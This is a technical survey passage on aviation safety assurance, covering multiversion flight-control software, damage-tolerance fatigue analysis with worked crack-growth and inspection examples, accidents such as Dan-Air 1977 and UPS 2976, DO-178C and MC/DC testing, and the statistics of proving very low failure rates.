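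Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that failures in different versions of a program are dependent, because the programs they test fail often enough to produce data. Programs good enough for flight controls would fail together too rarely for an experiment to show that their failures are independent. This is a reason not to claim a numerical probability that the versions will fail together, but using different versions may still make an aircraft safer. Butler and Finelli expected designers to use multiple versions because the idea makes intuitive sense.

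### Flight controls at Airbus and Boeing

Airbus used different programs in the A320's flight control computers. The aircraft has two elevator-aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler-elevator computers (SECs). The two types originally came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer has a command channel that moves the control surfaces and a monitoring channel that checks it with separately written software. If the channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer stops controlling the surfaces and another takes over.

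This arrangement protects against a broken chip and many mistakes in a single program. A fault in the ELAC software, such as the vulnerability in L104, can affect both ELACs, but the SECs run different programs and can still control the aircraft in pitch and roll. However, the monitor needs time to detect a disagreement, and the handover adds complexity. The JetBlue aircraft probably pitched down while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

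According to Littlewood and colleagues, this diversity was an additional reason for confidence in an aircraft that relied on software more than any earlier airliner. Airbus did not depend on it to get its aircraft certified. In 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs. Versions had disagreed in service, but temporary hardware faults might have caused some of those disagreements, and identical copies could have tolerated such faults too. They considered the record only weak evidence that diversity had helped.

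Boeing decided against having separate teams write their own programs for the 777, because keeping the teams independent would have meant restricting conversations between software engineers and the systems engineers who write the requirements. Those conversations are important for finding mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version. If the requirements for a thrust reverser defined an altimeter reading of zero as meaning that the aircraft had landed, three careful teams would all write programs with that fault.

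The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three channels that use different types of processor. Boeing used different compilers to translate essentially the same program for each type. The different processors protect against a design fault in one type of chip, and the different compilers protect against a mistake in translating the program, but neither protects against a fault in the program itself.

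The Airbus A320 and Boeing 777 can both fall back on simpler control modes. As an A320 loses computers or reliable data, its flight controls drop automatic protections in stages, until the sidestick moves the surfaces more or less directly. The 777 has a direct mode in which separate electronics convert the pilots' control movements into commands without using the primary computers. A simpler mode leaves out most of the complicated functions, so faults in those functions cannot affect it. Some backups may be simple enough to contain no design faults.

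A backup helps only if the crew or a monitor detects that the main system has gone wrong. On Qantas 72, the computers acted on false data that had passed their checks, and the aircraft pitched down before any simpler mode could prevent it. A rarely used backup can also have failed unnoticed, so it needs regular checks.

The original A320 had last-resort mechanical connections from the rudder pedals to the rudder and from the trim wheel to the horizontal tail. The 777 has cables to its horizontal tail and two of its spoilers. These connections let the pilots keep the aircraft roughly under control while they try to restore the computers or electrical power, but moving the surfaces still requires hydraulic pressure. The DC-10 over Iowa also had mechanical controls, which were useless once all three hydraulic systems had failed.

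## Structures designed on the assumption of an undetected crack

Metal parts often develop detectable cracks before they break. Every flight bends the wings, inflates the cabin and pulls on the engine mounts. If repeated often enough, loads far too small to break a part at once can start a crack and slowly lengthen it, a process called fatigue. The crack may grow for thousands of flights before the part breaks, which gives mechanics time to find it.

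In an approach called damage tolerance, engineers assume that a part already has a crack nobody has found, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule inspections to find it before it becomes dangerous. SKYbrary's *Damage Tolerance* (2024) calls this "safety by inspection". Under the FAA's *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1986), the damaged structure must withstand reasonable loads until someone detects the damage.

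### Three accidents that changed the rules

Designers of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, relied on a "safe life". They tested a structure to find how many flights it could survive, and airlines were to retire it well before then. In 1954 two Comets broke up in flight. Stress had concentrated around the squarish openings in the fuselage, and cracks formed there far sooner than the tests had indicated. One reason for the difference was that engineers had overpressurised the test fuselage beforehand, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the ones in service.

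After the Comet, designers turned to "fail-safe" structures, in which the remaining parts can carry the load if one breaks. The Boeing 707 met the rules this way. On 14 May 1977 a 707 cargo aircraft operated by Dan-Air lost the right half of its horizontal tail while approaching Lusaka in Zambia, and all six people aboard died. Fatigue had broken the uppermost of three long members, called chords, that ran along the tail's rear spar, and the other two failed when they should have carried the load.

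The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the error to an earlier model with a smaller tail and only two chords. Boeing had tested that tail with a broken chord, and used analysis alone to extend the result to the new design. Its engineers assumed the chord would break at the lug, the fitting that joins the tail to the fuselage, but the crack started 36 centimetres further out. Boeing had also replaced part of the aluminium skin with a steel plate to stiffen the tail. The engineers knew this would increase the load on the fasteners where the crack later began, but did not realise it would significantly reduce the tail's resistance to fatigue.

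According to the British findings in the National Academies' *Excerpts From Official Accident Reports*, the crack had been there for about 7,200 flights. The scheduled inspections were inadequate for finding a partial crack. They would probably have found a completely broken chord, but once the chord broke, the tail could not survive until the next inspection. When airlines checked the other 707s with this tail, they found cracks in the same chord on 38 of 521.

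In December 1978 the FAA began requiring damage tolerance evaluations, with inspections based on the results. The Dan-Air accident contributed to this change but was not its only cause, since the FAA had announced its rule review in November 1976, six months before the accident, according to the first edition of its damage tolerance guidance.

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost the upper skin along about a third of its fuselage while cruising near Maui, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. The skin had many small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes along a joint, which together weakened the metal between the holes until the cracks joined up. An inspection schedule based on one crack growing through sound metal does not allow for several cracks joining in this way.

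Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. By 2011 the FAA had issued about 100 airworthiness directives to address it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2011). The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) requires evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that such damage will not occur within the aircraft's design service life. One commenter objected that these tests had never predicted widespread damage that later became a problem in service. The FAA disagreed, calling the tests an "indispensable, although admittedly incomplete" source of information. It accepted that testing an airframe for two lifetimes could not rule out such damage, because aircraft differ in how they are built and flown. Since 2011 US rules have also required manufacturers to limit an airliner's total flights or hours, and it may not operate beyond that limit without further evidence.

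### From crack growth to an inspection interval

To schedule inspections for a wing fitting, engineers first assume that it contains a "rogue flaw", a manufacturing defect small enough to escape the factory's quality checks. For a crack at the edge of a bolt hole, they typically assume a size of 1.25 mm.

To calculate its growth, they can use a formula that the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

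growth per load cycle = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

ΔK measures how much the stress around the crack's tip rises and falls in each cycle. For a simple crack, it is proportional to the stress range in the part times the square root of the crack's length. Engineers find C and m by testing samples of the metal. For aluminium alloys, m is often between 3 and 4.

If m is 4 and each flight counts as one load cycle, growth per flight is proportional to the square of the crack's length, a. A crack twice as long therefore grows four times as fast. Adding up the growth over N flights gives

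1/a₀ − 1/a = kN

where a₀ is the starting length and k combines the metal's properties with the stress range. If k is 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ per millimetre per flight, the crack grows like this:

| Flights | Crack length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 mm |
| 20,000 | 2.0 mm |
| 30,000 | 3.0 mm |
| 40,000 | 5.7 mm |
| 45,000 | 10 mm |
| 50,000 | 50 mm |

The crack does most of its growing in the last 5,000 flights. If inspectors can detect it at 2 mm, they can find it from 20,000 flights onwards. If 50 mm is the critical size, beyond which the fitting could no longer carry the largest load the rules require, they have until 50,000. Dividing that period by three allows for three inspections:

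(50,000 − 20,000) ÷ 3 = 10,000 flights between inspections

Engineers commonly schedule the first inspection halfway through the time the assumed crack takes to become critical, which here means at 25,000 flights. Further inspections follow at 35,000 and 45,000. If each independently has a 0.9 probability of finding the crack, the probability that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one crack in a thousand. This is the risk for a fitting that has such a crack, and most have none. Using 0.9 each time is also a simplification, because the crack is about 2.4 mm long at the first inspection and 10 mm at the last, when it is much easier to find.

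Manufacturers objected when the FAA proposed basing every first inspection on a rogue flaw. They argued that this would bring forward many expensive inspections without making aircraft significantly safer. The FAA agreed to limit the requirement to parts with no backup and parts whose backup might fail before anyone found and repaired the first break. At Boeing's request, an industry association then asked the FAA to put this narrower requirement in its guidance instead of the rule. The FAA refused because guidance is not mandatory.

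### Errors in loads and inspections

The inspection schedule is very sensitive to the load estimate. If m is 4, a stress range 20 per cent higher than expected makes the crack grow about 2.1 times as fast (1.2⁴). The crack would then reach 50 mm after about 24,000 flights, before the first inspection. On the Dan-Air 707, Boeing's original fatigue analysis had left out the shaking of the tail when pilots raised the speed brakes after landing. Flight tests after the accident showed that these loads peaked at 80 per cent of the maximum on a typical flight.

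Repeated inspections may also miss a crack for the same reason. Suppose another part completely hides 5 per cent of cracks from the inspectors' probe, and each inspection finds 94.7 per cent of the rest. The average detection rate is still 90 per cent, but three inspections now miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or one crack in 20 instead of one in a thousand. More frequent inspections with the same probe would hardly help. Mechanics would need another method, or would have to remove the part that is in the way.

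Engineers are still working out how to allow for cracks that affect each other. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group* (2023) contains recommendations on crack interaction that an advisory committee sent the agency that year. But engineers can account for interaction only between cracks they expect, and a crack may start in a part they haven't considered critical.

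### UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet before crashing beyond the runway. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, reported that 15 people died: three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

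The rear of the pylon hung from the wing by two side-by-side lugs that held a single steel bearing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both broken lugs. In January 2026 the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* added that the bearing's outer ring had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove on the ring's inner surface and covered about 75 per cent of the fracture.

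Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) covers the NTSB's hearing in May 2026. Damage to the ring could change how the lugs shared the load, and the lugs could then bend or crack. The original damage tolerance analysis had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, meaning parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas, had calculated that if one lug broke, the other would hold. However, a broken bearing could damage both lugs. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness said the bearing should count as a principal structural element because its failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue.

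The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings in service, beginning in 2002. In September 2007 mechanics found a split ring and a cracked lug on an MD-11 that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety review board decided this was not a safety issue because its analysis showed practically no crack growth in the lug and it expected the second lug to hold anyway. An FAA adviser testified that the report of the cracked lug never entered the process for reviewing safety problems with the FAA, and that the report might have changed the decision if it had.

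Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new version in letters to airlines in 2008 and 2011. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. In the 2011 letter, Boeing did not prohibit airlines from fitting the old version as a replacement, and it said that a failed bearing would not endanger a flight. But former investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that in 1980 McDonnell Douglas had called failures of the bearing's ring a "safety of flight condition".

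UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to act. Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that Boeing had added a check for a displaced ring to the maintenance manual, but not to the approved schedule, which would have made the check compulsory. UPS says it relied on Boeing's assurances. UPS mechanics had last visually inspected the mount in October 2021, and they lubricated the pylon's bearings 17 days before the crash.

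A more thorough inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 flights. In the mid-2010s Boeing asked to postpone it to 29,260, using fatigue calculations from the MD-11's certification. According to The Vindicator's *NTSB* (2026), the FAA agreed after a month's review, although Boeing did not seem to have accounted for seven earlier bearing failures. The UPS aircraft had made 21,043 flights, so the original schedule would have required the inspection 1,143 flights before the accident. Whether it would have prevented the crash depends on how much damage inspectors could have detected by then.

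The original schedule was also too late for many of the bearings. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five failures before Boeing's request, all between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. A schedule calculated for lugs around an intact bearing could be badly wrong once the bearing had split.

After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s, found split rings on three and retired the fleet. The FAA allowed other MD-11s to fly again in May 2026. Airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, and *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (Flying Magazine, 2026) reports that the interval between lug inspections has fallen from 2,900 flights to 450. Replacing a bearing at a fixed age is a return to the safe-life method. The new limit is about two-thirds of the lowest known age at which an old bearing failed, which would be a modest margin if the new design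 had the same weakness.

In July 2026 the NTSB had still not determined the probable cause, and Funk expected its final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Gradual damage in metal and sudden failure in software

Damage tolerance works because a fatigue crack normally grows gradually. A single crack in sound metal usually passes through a range of detectable lengths before it becomes critical, and engineers can calculate how much a small error in the estimated stress would change the predicted growth rate. They can therefore test a limited number of loads and estimate crack growth at the loads in between.

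Software need not behave this way. If a thrust reverser's program treats an altimeter reading of zero as proof of landing, it may respond correctly at one foot and dangerously at zero. Correct results at a thousand nearby readings would not show that the program was getting closer to failure. The generator control units on the Boeing 787 would have shut down after about 248 days of continuous power, even though they worked as well after 247 days as on the first.

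In that case the counter had been rising all along, so an engineer who knew its limit could have calculated the time remaining, but only after discovering the fault. Some other software problems also develop gradually, such as a program slowly using up its memory, and engineers can monitor those without knowing which line of code is responsible. But design faults in general have no equivalent of crack length, so even engineers who assume that a program contains an undiscovered fault can't calculate how many flights they have left to find it.

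## Development standards in place of failure rates

Manufacturers show regulators that they followed a demanding process for writing and checking an aircraft's software. Regulators do not ask for the software's failure rate, because nobody has a credible way to show a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour before the aircraft enters service.

The FAA gives its reasons in its guidance on rule 25.1309. Engineers traditionally found design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly, and they can still do so if the system is simple. For a complex system, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list every state that the system and those it interacts with might be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. A program that takes only two 32-bit numbers as input has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000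 years.

The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work meant to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

### From severity to assurance level

The amount of work depends on how much harm an error could do. For the control software of a thrust reverser, the process runs like this:

1. In the functional hazard assessment, engineers class a reverser opening in flight as catastrophic.
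2. They develop the reverser system under ARP4754, a standard for whole aircraft and their systems from the engineering body SAE International. They write the system's requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and divide them between hardware and software. The severity of the failure condition sets the assurance level.
3. Programmers and testers work to that level under DO-178, the software standard from the US aviation body RTCA. A companion standard, DO-254, covers complex electronic hardware.

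The current edition, DO-178C (2011), is largely an update of DO-178B (1992). In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) counted the objectives that DO-178B sets at each level. The counts in DO-178C differ slightly.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178B | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Every condition in every decision, separately |
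| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives specify what developers must achieve, such as reviewed requirements or controlled versions of the code, but not how. For some objectives, someone outside the development team must do the checking, and the higher levels require this for more objectives. Apart from that, level A adds only one objective to level B, stricter test coverage, which makes it less surprising that the C-130J analysts found no significant difference between the two levels.

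Developers must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to its requirements. Code that traces back to no requirement may do something nobody intended.

Engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the agency's oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse. The argument for it is that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider would, and that the FAA could not supply as many people itself.

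### Coverage testing

Under DO-178, testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. Tests written from the code would not reveal that a programmer had forgotten a requirement. If the requirements-based tests do not run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The measure for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression in the program, and the conditions are its individual parts. Testers must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay the same.

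Suppose a reverser has three sensors that each indicate "ground" or "air", and it should unlock when at least two of them indicate "ground". The programmer makes a mistake and writes:

unlock if sensor 1 AND (sensor 2 OR sensor 3)

Four tests are enough for full MC/DC of this line:

| Test | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Program's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ground | Ground | Air | Unlock | Unlock |
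| 2 | Air | Ground | Air | Stay locked | Stay locked |
| 3 | Ground | Air | Air | Stay locked | Stay locked |
| 4 | Ground | Air | Ground | Unlock | Unlock |
| Not run | Air | Ground | Ground | Stay locked | Unlock |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in sensor 1, tests 1 and 3 only in sensor 2, and tests 3 and 4 only in sensor 3. The output changes in each pair. The program passes all four tests with 100 per cent coverage, but if sensor 1 fails and keeps indicating "air", the reverser won't unlock after landing. A careful tester working from the requirement would try all three pairs of sensors and find the fault, but 100 per cent coverage can be reached without doing so.

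MC/DC greatly reduces the number of tests for larger decisions. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. With 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, whereas testing all 69 billion or so combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second.

MC/DC also treats a comparison such as "height below 10 feet" as a single condition. Tests at zero and 1,000 feet would cover it but would miss the error if the programmer had typed 100 instead of 10. No coverage measure can reveal a wrong requirement, such as one that treats an altimeter reading of zero as proof of landing.

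Manufacturers have long complained about the cost of MC/DC. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 industry survey in which 74 per cent of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, who found that the extra tests needed for MC/DC revealed important errors and did not cost significantly more than lower levels of coverage. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that studies had yet to substantiate the benefits of MC/DC.

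Some of the benefit of MC/DC may come from work that developers must do before running any tests. Rushby points out that tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code itself. Trying to reach every branch also exposes code that no test can reach. A manufacturer that replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing might lose both advantages without realising it.

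### Approval with known faults

A product can pass all these checks and still have faults that its developers know about. They record each problem they find in a problem report, and any report not closed by the time of approval becomes an open problem report. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) sorts these into four classes, shown here with invented examples for a thrust reverser:

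| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules | The unlock signal can stay on briefly after a power interruption |
| Functional | Affects a function, but less seriously | A maintenance message names the wrong lock |
| Process | Developers departed from their plan, with no possible effect on safety or function | A test engineer used an out-of-date form |
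| Life cycle data | A document has a mistake in it | A design drawing has the wrong label |

The manufacturer should correct a significant problem before approval unless it can show that the effect on safety is acceptable. In the example, it might show that a second lock does not depend on the faulty signal. For significant and functional problems, engineers must find the technical cause and report any limits on the product's use. They must also consider whether open problems are related. Whether a problem is functional or significant depends on the aircraft, so a supplier that does not know must classify it as "significant". EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* uses the same four classes.

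Leaving a known fault in place can be safer than repairing it late, since the repair might introduce a worse fault. But engineers can judge this well only if they understand the fault, and a documented fault may still have triggers they haven't found.

### Whether a good process is enough

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times stricter than the limit for a hazardous one, yet for software the manufacturer meets it by doing more checks of the same general kind. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the checks concern whether the program is correct and do not produce a failure rate. One answer is to treat the checks as evidence that the program may have no dangerous faults. He and others express that possibility as a probability of perfection.

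In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled how they had described the regulators' position two decades earlier. In their paraphrase, regulators require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove that a system achieves it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called that a caricature, but Littlewood and Strigini considered their basic message still valid in 2011. They agreed that it was reasonable to build more critical software with stricter practices, but found little hard evidence of how much those practices improve the chances of success.

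Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, because demanding a number that nobody can justify tempts people to fool themselves. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend DO-178B, saying that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. If the analysis shows only limited grounds for confidence, they want regulators and the public to know. Society could then decide whether to accept the risk, set a less strict target at first or do without the system.

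The defenders' best evidence is the service record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no loss of an aircraft carrying passengers had been attributed to software failure. He called this "a comforting and surprising result". Rushby adds that software has also prevented accidents. Improved ground-proximity warnings, which require software, have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

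However, the operating record does not establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby concluded that the A320 family's 10⁸ hours of operation, without other evidence, show only that the catastrophic failure rate is probably no worse than about 10⁻⁸ per hour. In his 2011 paper, he suggested that the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, because software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in far fewer than a billion hours. This figure does not support a claim of 10⁻⁹ either, although it is not directly comparable with the catastrophic limit because none of those events destroyed an aircraft.

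### Errors in the requirements

Daniels and Rushby also wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The flight-control software in those aircraft did what its requirements specified, so whether the crashes count as software accidents depends on whether the requirements count as part of the software.

The same question arises with many earlier incidents. Daniels cites a list of incidents compiled by Peter Ladkin. In most of them, the software had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. Rushby attributes essentially all failures of flight software to requirements and none to programming errors.

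In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. In Jackson's simplified account, the software was required to keep reverse thrust disabled unless the wheels were turning, so that pilots could not use it in flight. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the software kept reverse thrust disabled, as its requirements specified. Jackson argues that if the engineers had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground, someone might have questioned whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of it.

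This is good evidence that DO-178 serves its purpose well, but it comes mostly from incident reports. Manufacturers do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about the faults that have caused trouble but not about those that haven't yet. After Rushby wrote, Boeing found a counter that could overflow in the 787's generator control units. That fault looks more like a programming error, although it turned up in a laboratory rather than in an accident.

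The defence is also a stronger argument for the software standard than for the safety of passengers. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, found that the standard relies on a separate process to supply safe requirements and assign the right software level. If the requirements are dangerous, developers who follow DO-178C may produce software that meets them and is therefore dangerous too. If engineers underestimate the severity of a failure, the software gets fewer checks than it needs. ARP4754 is supposed to prevent both mistakes, and Rushby suspects that the weak point is where developers turn its system requirements into software requirements under DO-178.

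### Why the standard seems to work

Rushby thinks the process is effective partly because of the industry around it. Investigators study accidents and incidents carefully, and committees use the lessons in later standards. New generations of airliner resemble the previous ones and arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a general standard that changes slowly can keep up. The few companies that write the software have mostly done so for a long time, and Airbus and Boeing work closely with them. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft extensively, beyond the testing they claim credit for under DO-178.

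If so, a change in those conditions might worsen the record. Rushby worried in 2011 that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety work, and supervising them less closely. He also noted that flight software tended to double in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stayed constant, the number of failures would grow just as fast.

People trying to save money argue that some DO-178B objectives are unnecessary, and Daniels also worried that the industry could drop one that matters because it doesn't know why the standard works. He wondered whether aircraft had depended on their software less than people assumed. On the Malaysia Airlines 777, the software failed but the captain could still land normally, so a clean accident record partly reflects the pilots' skill.

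He proposed an experiment to find out what the levels achieve. One team would take an existing open-source program and check it to level D. Another would check it to level C and then do the additional work for levels B and A, counting the defects found at each stage and the effort spent. The experiment would show which checks find more defects, but it would not measure how many dangerous defects remain after level A, or how the standard affects developers who use it from the start.

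### What formal proof adds

A test checks a program on one set of inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible set. Engineers express a required property in mathematical notation, then use software tools to prove that the program has it. For the three-sensor reverser, the property would be that it unlocks exactly when at least two sensors indicate "ground". The proof would fail, because the program gives the wrong output when only sensors 2 and 3 indicate "ground". Testers could try all eight combinations of three sensor readings, but a proof can also cover the 2⁶⁴ combinations of two 32-bit numbers.

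A supplement to DO-178C allows manufacturers to use proof in place of some tests. The analysis method must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but must not miss an error of the kind it is meant to detect. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, some of them from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that replacing some tests with proof was cost-effective for both companies because it saved time on work they had to repeat.

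A proof still depends on its assumptions, for example that the compiler translates the program correctly. To prove that the 787's counter would never overflow, an engineer would have had to assume that mechanics always switch the power off within 248 days. Writing down that assumption would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to attempt the proof. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so there is no good basis for quantifying the remaining doubt.

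The larger limitation is that engineers can prove only the properties they specify. A proof that the reverser unlocks whenever the altimeter reads zero would be valid but useless. Rushby recommends applying formal methods to the requirements themselves, and reports that the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins found this valuable for checking software requirements against safety properties. This can reveal requirements that allow a hazard, but only if someone has already recognised the hazard.

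### Making the argument explicit

In an assurance case, the manufacturer states its claims about a system, the evidence for each claim, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the assumptions. Under a standard such as DO-178C, the manufacturer supplies the evidence, but the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusion that the aircraft is safe is mostly unwritten.

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the objectives in DO-178C, but for some objectives they could find no stated reason in the standard or its supporting documents. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why they were necessary or why each belonged at a particular level. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to use a new method, because it must show that the method meets the intent of an objective when nobody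 recorded that intent.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers make such a case for each critical system. Its committee considered a good process necessary but not sufficient, since even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Jackson, who drew heavily on that study, adds that the case should leave no gaps for a reviewer to fill by intuition and should identify every unsupported assumption. Such a case would have identified Boeing's assumption that overheating in one cell of the 787 battery would not spread.

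An assurance case can also be a long document written to justify a decision already made. Rushby notes that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have since developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0, partly to counter this tendency. Authors and reviewers must look for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. They must answer each one with evidence, change the design or the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt and assess the risk. As far as possible, each conclusion should follow logically from the claims supporting it, so that any uncertainty lies in the evidence and the stated assumptions. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision.

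For the thrust reverser, one defeater would be "the altimeter might read zero in flight". Coverage tests and proofs based on the faulty requirement would never reveal that possibility, but a reviewer whose job is to attack the argument might think of it. If no reviewer does, they could accept the case with the fault still in the software.

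## How much failure-free operation can show

Reviewers may never think of the conditions that trigger a fault, but those conditions can still arise in daily use. Each hour of operation without a failure is therefore some evidence that the failure rate is low. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of hours and on how closely past use resembles future use.

### Three divided by the failure rate

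Suppose engineers want to show that a system fails less than once in a million hours on average. If its true rate were 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would have a 37 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failing, so a failure-free run of that length would not be surprising. The chance falls to 14 per cent for two million hours and 5 per cent for three million. After three million hours without a failure, either the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour or the engineers have seen a result that had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening.

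Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. To find the hours needed for any rate λ, they set the chance of survival to 0.05:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3/λ

For 99 per cent confidence, the required failure-free time is ln 100 ÷ λ, or about 4.6/λ. The table applies this formula to 10,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 40 million hours a year.

| Failure condition | Limit per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet, 95% | Time for the fleet, 99% |
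|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 days | 4 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 9 months | 14 months |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 75 years | 115 years |

That fleet is nearly as large as the whole A320 family, and it would have to fly for 75 years with the same software.

A single failure increases the operating time needed. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in t hours is e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which falls to 0.05 when t is about 4.7/λ. For the catastrophic limit, that is 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 119 years for the fleet. This applies only if engineers leave the fault in place, because correcting it changes the program and restarts the count. They should also choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan to stop at 3/λ after no failures but continue to 4.7/λ after one, an inadequate system has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it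 rises from 5 per cent to as much as 7.6 per cent.

A system whose failure rate is within the limit can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is a third of the limit λ, the chance of at least one failure in 3/λ hours is 63 per cent. Even if the true rate is a tenth of the limit, the system has a 26 per cent chance of failing the test.

### Testing before delivery

A manufacturer would like this evidence before any passengers board. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a laboratory test would take for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average.

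| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Stopping at the first failure also makes the test poor at detecting inadequate systems. If engineers set it up to reject an adequate system only 5 per cent of the time, they would accept one that fails ten times as often about 60 per cent of the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that to about 1 per cent, but would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

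Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure is 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour in use, 16 months for one input a day and 16 days for one a month. For flight controls, testing at that rate is no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli also expected systems with infrequent inputs to need more time for each one, because designers tend to use all the computing power they have.

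### The chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Under Bayes' theorem, the observer multiplies the prior weight on each possible rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

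To represent an observer with no useful prior belief, they gave every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the revised weight on λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

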